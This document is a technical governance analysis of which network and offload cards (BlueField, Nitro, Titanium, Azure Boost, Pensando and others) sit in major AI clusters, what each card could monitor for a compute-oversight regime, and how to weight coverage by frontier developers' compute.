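BlueField-3 is the best inference for the GB200 servers already at Abilene, because it is in Nvidia's design and in Oracle's existing GPU fleet. Oracle (2025) described its Zettascale10 system as the fabric underpinning the Abilene cluster, and Oracle has also announced that Zettascale10 will use BlueField-4 and scale to 800,000 GPUs. But BlueField-4 is planned for later servers and 800,000 GPUs is a design limit, so the announcement doesn't show that Abilene has either.

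Oracle also has its own card, which it calls both the Converged NIC and the Acceleron SmartNIC. In Oracle's earlier design, the customer controlled the server and its network card, while a separate computer outside the server, connected by an Ethernet cable, enforced Oracle's rules. Oracle has now combined the functions of the network card and the separate computer on a single chip. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter divides the memory and processing resources between the customer's part and Oracle's part. The hardware then prevents any change to the division.

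The design has several features that a governance regime would want, including secure boot, firmware attestation, and Oracle controls that the customer can't reach. Oracle also mentions starting servers remotely as a possible future feature, which could help prevent unlicensed machines from starting.

For now, the card does not extend the regime's coverage of AI compute. Oracle lists four types of server that support it (E6 Standard, E6 Dense, X12 Standard and A4 Standard), and none is a GPU server. The technical description mentions speeds of up to 800 Gb/s for GPU servers, so an analyst who read only that might wrongly count Oracle's whole GPU fleet as having the card.

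### AMD's cards, in racks and on order

Oracle also buys GPUs from AMD. AMD announced in 2025 that Oracle would be the first large cloud company to deploy AMD's MI355X GPUs, together with its Pensando networking. The Pensando brand covers both DPUs and plain NICs, so the name alone doesn't show which kind Oracle installed.

A larger order is for AMD's Helios rack, which holds 72 GPUs. Oracle planned to deploy an initial 50,000 MI450 GPUs starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mexico Business News' *Oracle, AMD to Launch AI Supercluster with 50,000 GPUs in 2026*. That quarter has ended, but the installed total should exclude these GPUs until there is confirmation that the racks are running.

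AMD says each GPU can have up to three 800 Gb/s Vulcano cards for traffic between GPUs. It describes a separate system, based on a Pensando DPU, for bringing data into the cluster. The order would fill about 694 racks and could include up to 150,000 Vulcano cards.

Sources disagree on whether those cards are DPUs. The Next Platform's *Oracle First In Line For AMD “Altair” MI450 GPUs, “Helios” Racks* expected each rack to have many "Vulcano" Pensando DPUs, but AMD calls Vulcano an AI NIC. If the cards are DPUs, the order would put DPUs on the back end for 50,000 GPUs, half as many GPUs as in the original Colossus. If they are not, the only DPUs are on the front end. AMD's label is the better guide for now, since AMD makes the card and sells other products as DPUs. The card's manual should settle the question.

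AMD's older Pollara card has at least reached test systems. AMD's *From Innovation to Deployment Ready* (2026) reports that the company deployed MRC "at scale in test clusters" with a leading cloud provider. Araujo and colleagues describe a Pollara cluster with 64 GPUs, which may not be one of those test clusters. Neither account describes frontier training on Pollara cards.

### Broadcom's Thor Ultra

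OpenAI writes that it has used MRC to train several models on hardware from Nvidia and Broadcom. The Broadcom hardware may have been only switches, so this doesn't show that OpenAI has trained a model with Thor Ultra, Broadcom's 800 Gb/s network card. Araujo and colleagues list Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switches and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network cards in the cluster that ran the 50,000-GPU job.

The paper mentions Thor Ultra only in a small test cluster with Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs. Converge Digest confirms that the card supports MRC at 800 Gb/s, but neither source shows that it is used in production.

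A large deployment of Thor Ultra or Pollara would barely change an estimate of DPU coverage, because both appear to be plain NICs. It would add compute to the total without putting a DPU on the back end.

### Meta

The card counts for Meta's 24,576-GPU H100 cluster establish where the cards are, but not whether any of them is a DPU.

Knowing whether a Meta cluster uses Ethernet or InfiniBand is not enough to identify its network cards. ConnectX and BlueField-3 cards support both, and an Ethernet cluster could also use Broadcom cards or Meta's own design. Meta's clusters may use different cards from one another.

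The estimate should therefore include Meta's clusters as a range. For confirming that servers exist, the H100 cluster contributes all 24,576 GPUs if its front-end cards are suitable DPUs, and none if its servers contain no DPUs. Counting unknown cards as non-DPUs would lower the estimate without evidence.

As with Colossus, *d* is zero unless Meta cooperates or a government can compel it to. If neither is the case, Meta's part numbers would not change the result.

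### Specialist clouds and announced orders

Several smaller cloud companies have announced purchases from Nvidia. Crusoe's head of product told Converge Digest that deploying BlueField-4 was an important step. According to Nvidia, Nebius said it had adopted Spectrum-6 early. Nvidia pairs that switch with plain ConnectX-9 cards. In these statements, neither company said which cards its older GPU servers use.

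Some announcements about BlueField-4 concern the storage processor of that name. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, Lambda, Mistral and Oracle were among eight companies that committed to storage systems built on this processor. These commitments do not show that the companies' training servers have DPUs.

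| Company | Announcement | Relevant cards | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50,000 AMD MI450 GPUs | Up to three Vulcano cards per GPU, plus a Pensando DPU | Due to begin in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Oracle | Zettascale10, designed for up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs | BlueField-4 | Planned |
| CoreWeave | BlueField-4 with Astra | BlueField-4, controlling the back-end cards | Planned; Vera Rubin racks running by July 2026 |
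| Crusoe | BlueField-4 | BlueField-4 | Planned |
| SpaceXAI, Nebius and Tesla | Spectrum-6 switches | ConnectX-9 on the back end | Among the first adopters; quantities not given |
| CoreWeave, Lambda, Mistral and Oracle | BlueField-4 storage | Storage processors, with no GPUs | Committed; systems due in the second half of 2026 |

Announced orders can help forecast coverage, but adding them to an estimate of present coverage would count GPUs that may not be running yet. It could also count the same GPUs twice, since a cloud company and the AI developer that rents from it may both announce the same cluster. Listing each GPU under the company that operates it avoids double counting, and that company usually also controls the front-end DPU.

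### Where each cluster belongs

The table below sorts the clusters by the position of their DPU-class hardware, whatever mode it is in. The counts come from different dates and GPU generations, so they need converting to H100-equivalents before they are added.

No cluster can yet be placed in the "no DPU" group. Companies announce only the cards they buy, so showing that a cluster has no DPU on either network would require a complete parts list.

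| Group | Cluster | Accelerators | Back-end card | Front-end card | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPU on the back end | Colossus, first phase | 100,000 Hopper GPUs | BlueField-3 SuperNIC | Probably ConnectX-7 | October 2024 | Back end: vendor and outside visit. Front end: inference |
| DPU on the front end only | CoreWeave's InfiniBand clusters | Most or all of 250,000 Nvidia GPUs | Probably ConnectX-7 | BlueField DPUs, including BlueField-3 | March 2025 | Count: outside analyst. Back end: inference. Front end: operator and vendor |
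| DPU on the front end only | Abilene (Oracle and OpenAI) | Not established; OpenAI has run jobs of up to 75,000 GPUs at unnamed sites | ConnectX-8 | Probably BlueField-3 | May 2026 | Back end: operator and vendor, with the site matched by inference. Front end: inference |
| DPU on the front end only | Vera Rubin racks at CoreWeave and Oracle | Not established | Probably ConnectX-9 | Probably BlueField-4, perhaps with control over the back end | July 2026 | Racks: outside report. Cards: inference |
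| No DPU | None confirmed | | | | | |
| Unknown | Colossus, second phase | 100,000 more Hopper GPUs, under way in 2024 | Perhaps BlueField-3 SuperNIC | Unknown | October 2024 | Count: vendor. Cards: inference |
| Unknown | Colossus 2 | Not established | Unknown | Unknown | | None for the cards |
| Unknown | Meta's H100 cluster | 24,576 H100s | One card per GPU, model unknown | Two cards per server, model unknown | 2024 | Layout: operator. Models: none |
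| Unknown | Oracle's MI355X servers | Not established | Pensando, model unknown | Unknown | 2025 | Vendor announcement |
| Unknown | Existing clusters at Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda | Not established | Unknown | Unknown | | None for the cards |

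## Clouds that build their own offload cards

Amazon, Google and Microsoft were using their own offload cards before they filled data centres with GPUs, and their cloud software depends on those cards. When one of them buys a GB200 rack, it has good reason to install its own card instead of Nvidia's BlueField. An analyst who assumed the rack followed Nvidia's reference design could count DPUs the company never bought and miss others installed where that design has none.

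### Amazon's Nitro System

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers under the name EC2. The AWS document *The components of the Nitro System* describes a modern EC2 server as a main board, which runs the customer's software, and one or more Nitro Cards attached over PCIe. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design team, developed the chip on each card. The cards provide all the server's network and storage connections. The main card, the Nitro Controller, also has its own encrypted solid-state drive and manages the rest of the machine. Nitro is therefore DPU-class hardware, although it runs only firmware that AWS has written and signed.

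The way a Nitro server starts is important for governance:

1. The Nitro Controller starts from code fixed in its chip and checks each later stage of its own firmware. If it detects a change, the data needed to continue stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
2. Meanwhile, a separate Nitro Security Chip on the main board holds the server's main processors in reset by controlling their physical reset pins.
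3. The controller checks the main board's firmware.
4. If the firmware passes, the controller instructs the security chip to release the processors, and the server starts.

This is the closest that any system considered so far comes to a licence lock. A Nitro server's processors cannot run until the controller releases them, whereas the owner of a Blackwell server with a BlueField card could start it from a local drive. AWS could in principle add a licence check before step 4. Without a running host to give them work, the server's GPUs would be of little use. The security chip also stops a bare-metal tenant from altering the firmware, but it would not restrain AWS, which writes the controller's firmware and could move the GPUs to another board.

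Nitro is less suited to sending alerts. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, its components never initiate outbound communication in production and only answer authorised requests. This design suits a location check, in which the verifier sends a challenge and times the reply. For continuous reporting, AWS would have to query the cards regularly or change the design.

### Gradients on AWS pass through AWS's own cards

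AWS servers exchange training traffic through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* explains that training software bypasses the operating system and passes data directly to the EFA device. On Nvidia servers, the device can read and write GPU memory through GPUDirect. Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, has an equivalent to GPUDirect. Ordinary internet-protocol (IP) traffic uses a different device, the Elastic Network Adapter.

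On most of these servers, the same physical cards do the work of both devices. AWS's *Maximize network bandwidth on Amazon EC2 instances with multiple network cards* states that EFA and IP traffic share the same resources, so bandwidth used by one is unavailable to the other. These servers therefore largely lack the division between front-end and back-end cards that determined most of the results for Nvidia's designs.

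| AWS server | Nvidia GPUs | Nitro version | Network cards, as AWS counts them | Maximum EFA bandwidth | EFA bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 8 H100 | 4 | 32 | 3,200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| P6-B200 | 8 B200 | 6 | 8 | 3,200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| P6e-GB200, one tray | 4 Blackwell | 6 | Up to 17 | 1,600 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| P6-B300 | 8 B300 | 6 | 17 | 6,400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |

The card counts in the table don't reliably reflect the hardware. P5 has four times as many cards as P6-B200 for the same number of GPUs and the same bandwidth. In the GB200 tray, sixteen of the seventeen "cards" are connections on eight physical cards, two per card. The seventeenth carries only IP traffic, as does one card in P6-B300.

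Amazon says that all of its Nvidia and Trainium instances are built on Nitro and connected through EFA. If this is literally true, *a*, the share of compute in servers with a DPU, is 100% for the AI servers it rents out. It would also mean that gradients pass through AWS's hardware on their way between servers, so *b* should be close to 100% even for recognising training.

The value of *c* is much less certain. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), published before the racks shipped, expected Amazon's back-end card to differ from its standard Nitro cards and to be built mostly for performance. AWS says that its specialised Nitro Cards share the controller's chip and base firmware designs. If that applies to the back-end card, the card would have a capable processor. That processor, like the one on a BlueField-3, could count and sample traffic at 400 Gb/s but not read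 all of it.

AWS's rules for EFA would make hashing incoming and outgoing data somewhat easier. EFA traffic can't leave a customer's private network or cross between availability zones, which are AWS's separate groups of data centres. A verifier who trusted AWS to enforce this could skip EFA traffic and hash only IP and storage traffic. On P5, IP traffic is limited to 800 Gb/s, a quarter of the total bandwidth. AWS also has a card in every AI server, which avoids the problem of one unmonitored server sending out the other servers' results.

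Encryption makes the card a more important place to monitor traffic. Recent Nitro Cards encrypt the traffic between servers, and AWS says the keys are readable only in the cards' protected memory, where neither customers nor AWS staff can reach them. If the encryption covers EFA traffic, a tap on the cables would record data that nobody could read. A regulator could ask AWS to inspect the data on the card instead, but AWS would have to weaken a protection it advertises to customers.

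### Trainium and Anthropic's clusters

AWS says its Trn1 and Trn2 servers, which use the first two generations of Trainium, support EFA and direct transfers to the accelerator. NeuronLink, a scale-up link, joins up to 64 Trainium2 chips into one system called an UltraServer. Nitro Cards carry the traffic between UltraServers but not the traffic that stays on NeuronLink. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have much the same blind spot. The two companies' systems may become more alike, since Nvidia says AWS is designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink.

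Users can also arrange jobs so that less traffic passes through the cards. AWS's *Use P6e-GB200 UltraServers with Amazon EKS* recommends placing a workload within one UltraServer for the best performance. A frontier training run is far too large to fit in one, but a small experiment might never use EFA.

Amazon built a large Trainium2 cluster, Project Rainier, for the AI developer Anthropic. Amazon's statement about its instances suggests that Nitro Cards carry all the gradients that pass between Rainier's UltraServers, if the cluster consists of standard EC2 servers. A cluster built for one customer could differ from the standard design.

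If the inference is correct, Anthropic's cluster on AWS would be easier to monitor than most others in this inventory, because the cards would be on the gradient path and Amazon, rather than Anthropic, would control them. Colossus also has DPU-class cards on the gradient path, but xAI presumably controls them. CoreWeave controls its DPUs independently of its tenants, but they sit on the front end. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, however, so the estimate of *d* should depend on what the law requires of Amazon rather than on an assumption that it would cooperate voluntarily.

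### Google's Titanium and Intel's IPU

According to Google Cloud, its offload system, Titanium, includes security chips that act as a root of trust, an offload card in the server, and other processors "deployed throughout the data center" that take on network and storage work. A monitor on the card might therefore record only part of the system's activity, and a count of cards would exclude the processors outside the server.

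Google Cloud lists C3, C4, N4D and Z3 among the virtual machine types that use Titanium, but it lists no GPU or TPU types. The list is incomplete, so it doesn't show whether Google's AI servers use Titanium.

Google's other offload hardware comes from Intel. Intel says it designed its E2000 IPU with Google, and Converge Digest reports that the two companies agreed in 2026 to continue developing custom IPUs. In the announcement, Google's Amin Vahdat said CPUs and infrastructure acceleration matter for AI systems "from training orchestration to inference". Orchestration means coordinating a job, which does not require the IPU to carry gradients.

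Google seems to have used IPUs for back-end traffic in the past. Patel and colleagues write that it had used custom back-end cards from suppliers such as Intel, but would use Nvidia's ConnectX-8 in its GB200 servers. They attribute the change to the engineering work custom cards require. The standard water-cooling block fits only Nvidia's cards, so a company that replaces them needs an adapter board, extra PCIe switches and a taller tray with room for air cooling. Amazon replaced them despite the extra work and delay.

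If Patel and colleagues are right, some of Google's older GPU servers have a DPU-class card on the gradient path, as Colossus does, while Google's GB200 servers use plain NICs on the back end. Buying the newer hardware would then have reduced what a DPU-based regime could observe at Google, even though Google continued to develop IPUs.

### What a card could observe of a TPU training run

Google trains its own models mainly on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Data moves between TPUs over Google's inter-chip interconnect (ICI) and never passes through a network card. Patel and colleagues class ICI with NVLink as a scale-up network. Cables connect each chip directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and optical switches join blocks of 64 chips into larger systems.

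NVLink has the same property, but on a far smaller scale. Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, comes in pods of up to 9,216 chips, 128 times as many as in an NVL72 rack. An Ironwood chip is rated at 4,614 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic and an H100 at 1,979, so a full pod has the 8-bit computing power of about 21,500 H100s. That is nearly as much as Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s, where every gradient sent between servers passes through a network card.

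The cards in a TPU system connect the host servers to the rest of the data centre. With four chips per host, a full pod has 2,304 hosts. Suppose Google trained a trillion-parameter model in one pod and every host had a card that could log its traffic.

The cards would carry the training data in, but the volume would be small for text. If the pod processed 10 million tokens per second at four bytes each, the text would arrive at 40 MB per second, or about 17 KB per second per card when divided among the hosts. That would be easy to overlook among other traffic. Images and video would produce much more.

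The forward and backward passes would then run entirely within the pod. Chips would exchange partial results and gradients over ICI, and the cards would record none of that traffic.

Checkpoints would be easier to spot. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 2 TB, and a checkpoint would also include other data that the training software needs to resume. If the work were divided evenly, each host would write at least 0.87 GB. A transfer of that size would be unremarkable in one card's log, but anyone who combined the logs could see 2,304 servers writing at least 2 TB in total at the same time.

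The result changes if the run uses more than one pod. Suppose two pods train copies of the model and combine their gradients after every update. Each pod has to send about 2 TB to the other, which again comes to 0.87 GB per host. With an update every ten seconds, each card would carry about 87 MB per second in regular bursts, which even a plain NIC could count.

A card-based regime could therefore recognise a training run across several pods, at least from its traffic pattern, but would have only indirect evidence of a run inside one pod. A bandwidth cap would have the same weakness, because a TPU pod is more than 150 times as powerful as the 128-GPU pods in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, and a developer could train a very large model inside one without exceeding the cap.

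A regulator could ask Google for a record of its optical switch settings. Google has to set these switches to join blocks of chips into a large system, so the record would show how many chips had worked together. It would be more informative than the card logs, but Google would produce it, and it would not come from a DPU.

Google designs the TPU and its interconnect, operates the cluster and develops the model, so *d* is zero by default for Google's own training. It could be higher for TPUs that Google rents to other developers, because Google controls the hosts' network cards and could use them to monitor its tenants.

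### Azure Boost and Microsoft's Nvidia clusters

Microsoft has used programmable network cards in all of its Azure servers since 2015, according to Lockwood's *Azure SmartNIC*. In the early design, Microsoft placed an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture) between an ordinary network card and the cable to the switch. These early cards were not DPUs. A later card, the Microsoft Azure Network Adapter (MANA), fits the definition of a DPU because it combines an FPGA with an Arm processor that runs Microsoft's version of Linux. The value of *a* for an Azure server therefore depends on the age of the server.

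A Microsoft server with "Azure Boost" does not necessarily contain the Azure Boost DPU. Azure Boost is Microsoft's general name for moving cloud work off the main processor, and Lockwood reports that Microsoft described its GB200 servers as having a 200 Gb/s Azure Boost network card. The Azure Boost DPU is a different product. Sindhu (2024) introduced it in *Enhancing infrastructure efficiency with Azure Boost DPU* as a new kind of processor for storing and moving large amounts of data. Blocks and Files' *Microsoft bolsters Azure infra with Fungible-derived DPU* traces it to Fungible, a DPU company that Microsoft bought, and reports that Microsoft called the chip its first in-house DPU.

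The card in the GB200 servers is probably a version of MANA, since both run at 200 Gb/s. Microsoft's launch video shows the model number A-2051, which an inspector could look for on an installed card.

Microsoft uses Nvidia's plain NICs on the back end. It lists four ConnectX-7 InfiniBand connections for each GB200 server, which has four GPUs. It gives their speed as 400 GB/s, but this must be a typo for 400 Gb/s, because Microsoft gives 400 Gb/s per GPU when it compares the GB200 with its successor, the GB300. The GB300 has 800 Gb/s per GPU.

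One of Microsoft's GB300 clusters serves OpenAI. According to Nvidia, it has 4,608 GPUs in 64 racks, with ConnectX-8 cards on the back end. Microsoft says the design can scale to tens of thousands of GPUs. As long as Microsoft keeps these cards, the back end will have no DPU at any size.

In a GB200 server, the Azure Boost card provides 200 of the 1,800 Gb/s of network bandwidth, or 11%. If Microsoft used the same card in its GB300 servers, the share would fall to about 6%. From its position, the card could still confirm that a server exists and perhaps hash the data entering and leaving, but it could not observe gradients. At 200 Gb/s, it would have less data to hash than most of Nvidia's designs. The result is therefore much the same as for CoreWeave's servers, though a regime would need different software for Microsoft's.

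### Whether BlueField stays in the rack

Patel and colleagues predicted in July 2024 that most buyers of GB200 racks would not use BlueField-3. They expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft to keep their own front-end cards, which were cheaper over their lifetime and already worked with their software. They expected only Amazon to also replace the ConnectX cards on the back end.

Later evidence supports much of this. AWS's documentation describes a GB200 tray with eight physical cards that carry both EFA and IP traffic, whereas Nvidia's layout has four ConnectX-7s and two BlueField-3s. Microsoft's GB200 servers have an Azure Boost card, as predicted. Patel and colleagues also argued that two BlueField-3s per tray was more than most customers needed, and Nvidia's GB300 design has only one.

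Their predictions were less reliable for smaller clouds. They expected Oracle to be the only major customer to use BlueField-3 on the front end, but CoreWeave says it has BlueField DPUs in every server. Their prediction about Google is therefore probable but unconfirmed.

| Company | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Own cards on both networks (AWS's documents) | Probably the same, since AWS says the servers use Nitro | Supports Nitro and EFA; some ConnectX cards on order |
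| Google | Own card on the front end and ConnectX-8 on the back end (analysts' forecast) | Not established | Google's own network design; cards not established |
| Microsoft | Own card on the front end and ConnectX-7 on the back end (Microsoft and an outside observer) | ConnectX-8 on the back end; front-end card not established | Probably ConnectX-9 on the back end; front-end card not established |

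In an announcement carried by Zawya, AWS says its GB300 systems run on Nitro. The evidence is weakest in the Vera Rubin column. Mitchell reports that racks are running at Google and Microsoft, and that Google connects them with a network called Virgo, but does not identify the cards. Microsoft is also among the first companies to deploy Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches, whose matching card is the ConnectX-9. Nvidia names Microsoft as a user of its Spectrum-X Ethernet, which pairs the switches with ConnectX cards.

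We therefore do not know whether Google or Microsoft keeps BlueField-4 in its Vera Rubin racks. This matters more than it did for earlier generations, because BlueField Astra needs BlueField-4 to control the back-end cards, which are ConnectX-9s. If either company substituted its own DPU, that DPU would not control the ConnectX-9s unless the company built an equivalent of Astra. Google rents its Vera Rubin servers as bare metal, so without such a system the tenant might control the back-end cards. StorageReview reports that the design can scale to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several. Those figures are limits rather than installed totals, but they show how much compute could depend on which DPU the racks use.

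Amazon may also be moving towards Nvidia's cards in some of its servers. In March 2026, AWS announced that it would add more than a million Nvidia GPUs, beginning that year. The Star's *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027* (2026) reports that the deal includes Nvidia's Spectrum networking chips, and BTW Media adds that the wider collaboration covers ConnectX. Neither report gives the number of GPUs that will use them. If AWS put ConnectX cards on the back end, those GPUs would not have Nitro on the gradient path. The GPUs in this deal therefore belong in a separate segment, with one estimate for a Nitro back end and one for ConnectX.

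For existing GB200 racks, Nvidia's reference design matches Microsoft's back end but not its front end, and it matches neither at AWS. Suppose all of a fleet's compute were in AWS's GB200 servers. An analyst who relied on Nvidia's design would put the maximum coverage for recognising training at zero, because the design has only ConnectX-7s on the back end. AWS uses its own cards there, so the maximum could be as high as 100% if the processors on those cards can recognise training. The analyst would also assume that software written for BlueField could run on the front end, which may have no BlueField.

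Patel and colleagues also report that xAI runs its BlueField-3 cards in NIC mode, because the first version of Spectrum-X needed BlueField-3 as its back-end card. They wrote this before Nvidia announced the details of Colossus, so their report is not based on the finished cluster. It is still more direct than the circumstantial evidence that the cards remain in their shipped mode, and it strengthens the case for counting Colossus as zero until xAI changes the setting.

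### China

Chinese cloud companies have also developed their own offload cards. Alibaba introduced its Cloud Infrastructure Processing Unit (CIPU) in 2022 to do much the same work as Nitro, Huawei's cloud servers use a card called Qingtian, and Tencent and ByteDance have cards of their own. Any of these cards might serve only the front end, as Microsoft's does.

Analysts should assess clusters with imported Nvidia accelerators separately from those with Chinese ones. For Nvidia clusters, they can use the same tests as elsewhere, starting with the part numbers of the back-end cards.

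Huawei's domestic systems are closer to Google's. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips over a scale-up network, more than five times as many as in an NVL72 rack. Traffic within that group bypasses the network cards. A separate RDMA network connects the systems to each other, while the Qingtian card links the servers to the rest of the data centre. That would put the DPU on the front end, where gradients would not pass through it. Huawei has announced a successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips. If Huawei delivers it at that size, a card-based regime would have nearly as large a blind spot as in a TPU pod.

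Until someone has checked the cards in each company's clusters, an estimate should include these fleets as a range, with *a* from zero to 100%. The range makes little difference for a regime based on American law, because Chinese operators would have no reason to cooperate and *d* would be zero. The range does matter for a treaty, but in-house cards would make the lack of mutual trust even harder to overcome, because each side's cards would come from the companies under inspection.

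### What a regime would need from each company

The same governance function could get a very different result at each company, even though all three have capable cards.

| Function | AWS's Nvidia and Trainium servers | Google's TPU pods | Microsoft's GB200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm existence and location | Yes, when a verifier asks | Probably, for the hosts | Probably |
| Refuse to start | Yes, if AWS adds a licence check | Not established | Not established |
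| Hash everything in and out | Right position; processing power not established | Right position; processing power not established | Right position; processing power not established |
| Recognise training | Patterns and perhaps samples, between servers | Patterns between pods; only indirect signs within one | No |
| Cap bandwidth between pods | Plausible | Of little use, because one pod is so large | No |

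A regulator could not write one program and install it on all of these cards, so each company's engineers would have to build the function themselves. BlueField software runs on Nvidia's hardware and uses Nvidia's programming tools. Nitro accepts only firmware that AWS has signed, MANA combines Microsoft's Linux with an FPGA, and Google divides its offload work between cards and separate processors.

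The regulator could instead specify the result, such as a signed hourly record of how much data each server exchanged and with which other servers, and let each company decide how its cards produce it. Auditors would then have to examine a separate implementation at every company and check that the records were comparable, because one card might count retransmitted packets that another ignored.

Once the software existed, installing it could be fairly quick. AWS says it can update the critical firmware on Nitro Cards with almost no noticeable effect on customers' running workloads. Switching a BlueField-3 to DPU mode, by contrast, would interrupt the server.

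So far, outside checks of these systems have helped customers decide whether to trust the provider, but they haven't addressed a regulator's concerns. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that supported AWS's claims about Nitro's design. It also lists a 2025 feature that lets customers confirm that their servers run trusted software. A regulator would need to know that AWS had installed the monitoring firmware on every card and hadn't altered it, but AWS holds the keys that sign that firmware.

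Still, a government would have to negotiate with only a few companies, and each could apply an agreement to its whole fleet, so *d* would change in unusually large steps. If AWS agreed to confirm the location of its servers, all of its AI compute would probably soon become reachable for that purpose. Without AWS's agreement, the Nitro Cards in those servers would contribute nothing, because only AWS can load software onto them.

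## Calculating the share of frontier compute

If Amazon refused, the regime's loss of coverage would depend on how much frontier compute Amazon's cards serve. An estimate of coverage therefore has to weight each company's cards by the compute they serve. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates which companies own the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, whether or not they own it.

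The weights below start from these datasets, and the card positions come from the inventory in the previous sections. The coverage percentages are our own calculations from the two, not Epoch AI's.

Both datasets calculate H100-equivalents (H100e) from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s and a Trainium2 chip as about 0.66. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ from these paper specifications. In most of its 90% confidence intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

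### Three possible denominators

The broadest denominator is all AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The difference reflects an assumed one-quarter delay between sale and operation.

Epoch AI puts 71% of the total with five "hyperscalers", the largest data-centre companies. The table divides the 20 million by owner.

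| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | Published estimate; about 3.7 million is TPUs |
| Microsoft | 3.6 | Remainder of the hyperscalers' 71% |
| Amazon | 2.3 | Calculated; about half is Amazon's own chips |
| Meta | 2.3 | Published estimate |
| Oracle | 1.0 | Calculated from its share of Nvidia's sales |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | Published estimate of just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
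| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Published estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | Published estimate |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | Remainder |

The calculated rows use sales shares from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Amazon and 7 to 8% to Oracle. The same calculation for Microsoft, using its 21% share and adding its AMD chips, gives only about 3 million, so the remainder in the table may be too high.

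Smuggled chips fall under "everyone else". Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in breach of US export controls in 2024 and 2025. The upper end is 8% of all AI compute, and the owners of these servers have strong reason to hide them.

This denominator suits a regime meant to find every large cluster. It is too broad for measuring frontier development, because it includes the chips Meta and Google use to select advertisements and those that small cloud providers rent to ordinary businesses.

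A narrower choice is to count only the largest sites. Epoch AI lists the five with the most computing power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100e), Oracle's Abilene site for OpenAI (1,019,000), Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000). Together they have 4.85 million H100e.

The five sites are an attractive denominator because they are few enough for inspectors to visit. But none of them belongs to Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so an estimate based on them would leave out TPUs altogether. Even the full list of tracked sites is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites it covered in September 2026 held 44% of global AI compute.

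The third choice is the compute that frontier developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
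| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.13 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million in operation. The lower ends of the intervals add up to 4.3 million and the upper ends to 8.8 million, but the true total is unlikely to be at either extreme because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The main estimate uses this third denominator because it is closest to the compute that a regime for frontier AI would be designed to reach. It includes inference as well as training because a developer can often move servers from one use to the other. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. The denominator excludes Chinese developers, so the results apply only to the five American ones.

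### Counting each chip once

Epoch AI counts rented compute under the cloud company that owns it, but the developer figures count it under the tenant. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2.9 million H100e, nearly all of it rented, to the owners' 20 million would therefore overstate the total by about 15%.

This kind of error is easy to make. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records that Oracle's Nvidia chips were also counted in the "Other" category until April 2026, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

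Adding up each company's compute can count the same chip more than once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's two largest customers supplied 45% and 20% of its revenue in early 2026, and identifies them as almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft gets compute from smaller clouds and rents some of it to its own customers. A GPU in a CoreWeave building could therefore be counted three times, as CoreWeave's property, Microsoft's capacity and a third company's compute.

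To avoid this, the estimate weights each chip according to the developer that uses it, but determines the network card and the willingness to cooperate by the company that owns the server. If OpenAI rents a CoreWeave server through Microsoft, the estimate counts the server once, under OpenAI, with CoreWeave's BlueField card.

A cluster's tenant can also change. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, but in the December 2025 data the cluster still belongs under SpaceXAI. An update would move it to Anthropic, making SpaceXAI a landlord that could monitor a tenant instead of a developer inspecting itself. That could raise *d*, the share of compute whose controllers cooperate, for the only cluster known to have BlueField-3 cards on its back end.

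### Dividing the 6.13 million

The developers' compute totals have to be split by hardware owner and generation, because these determine which network card a cluster uses. Published data supports some of these splits better than others.

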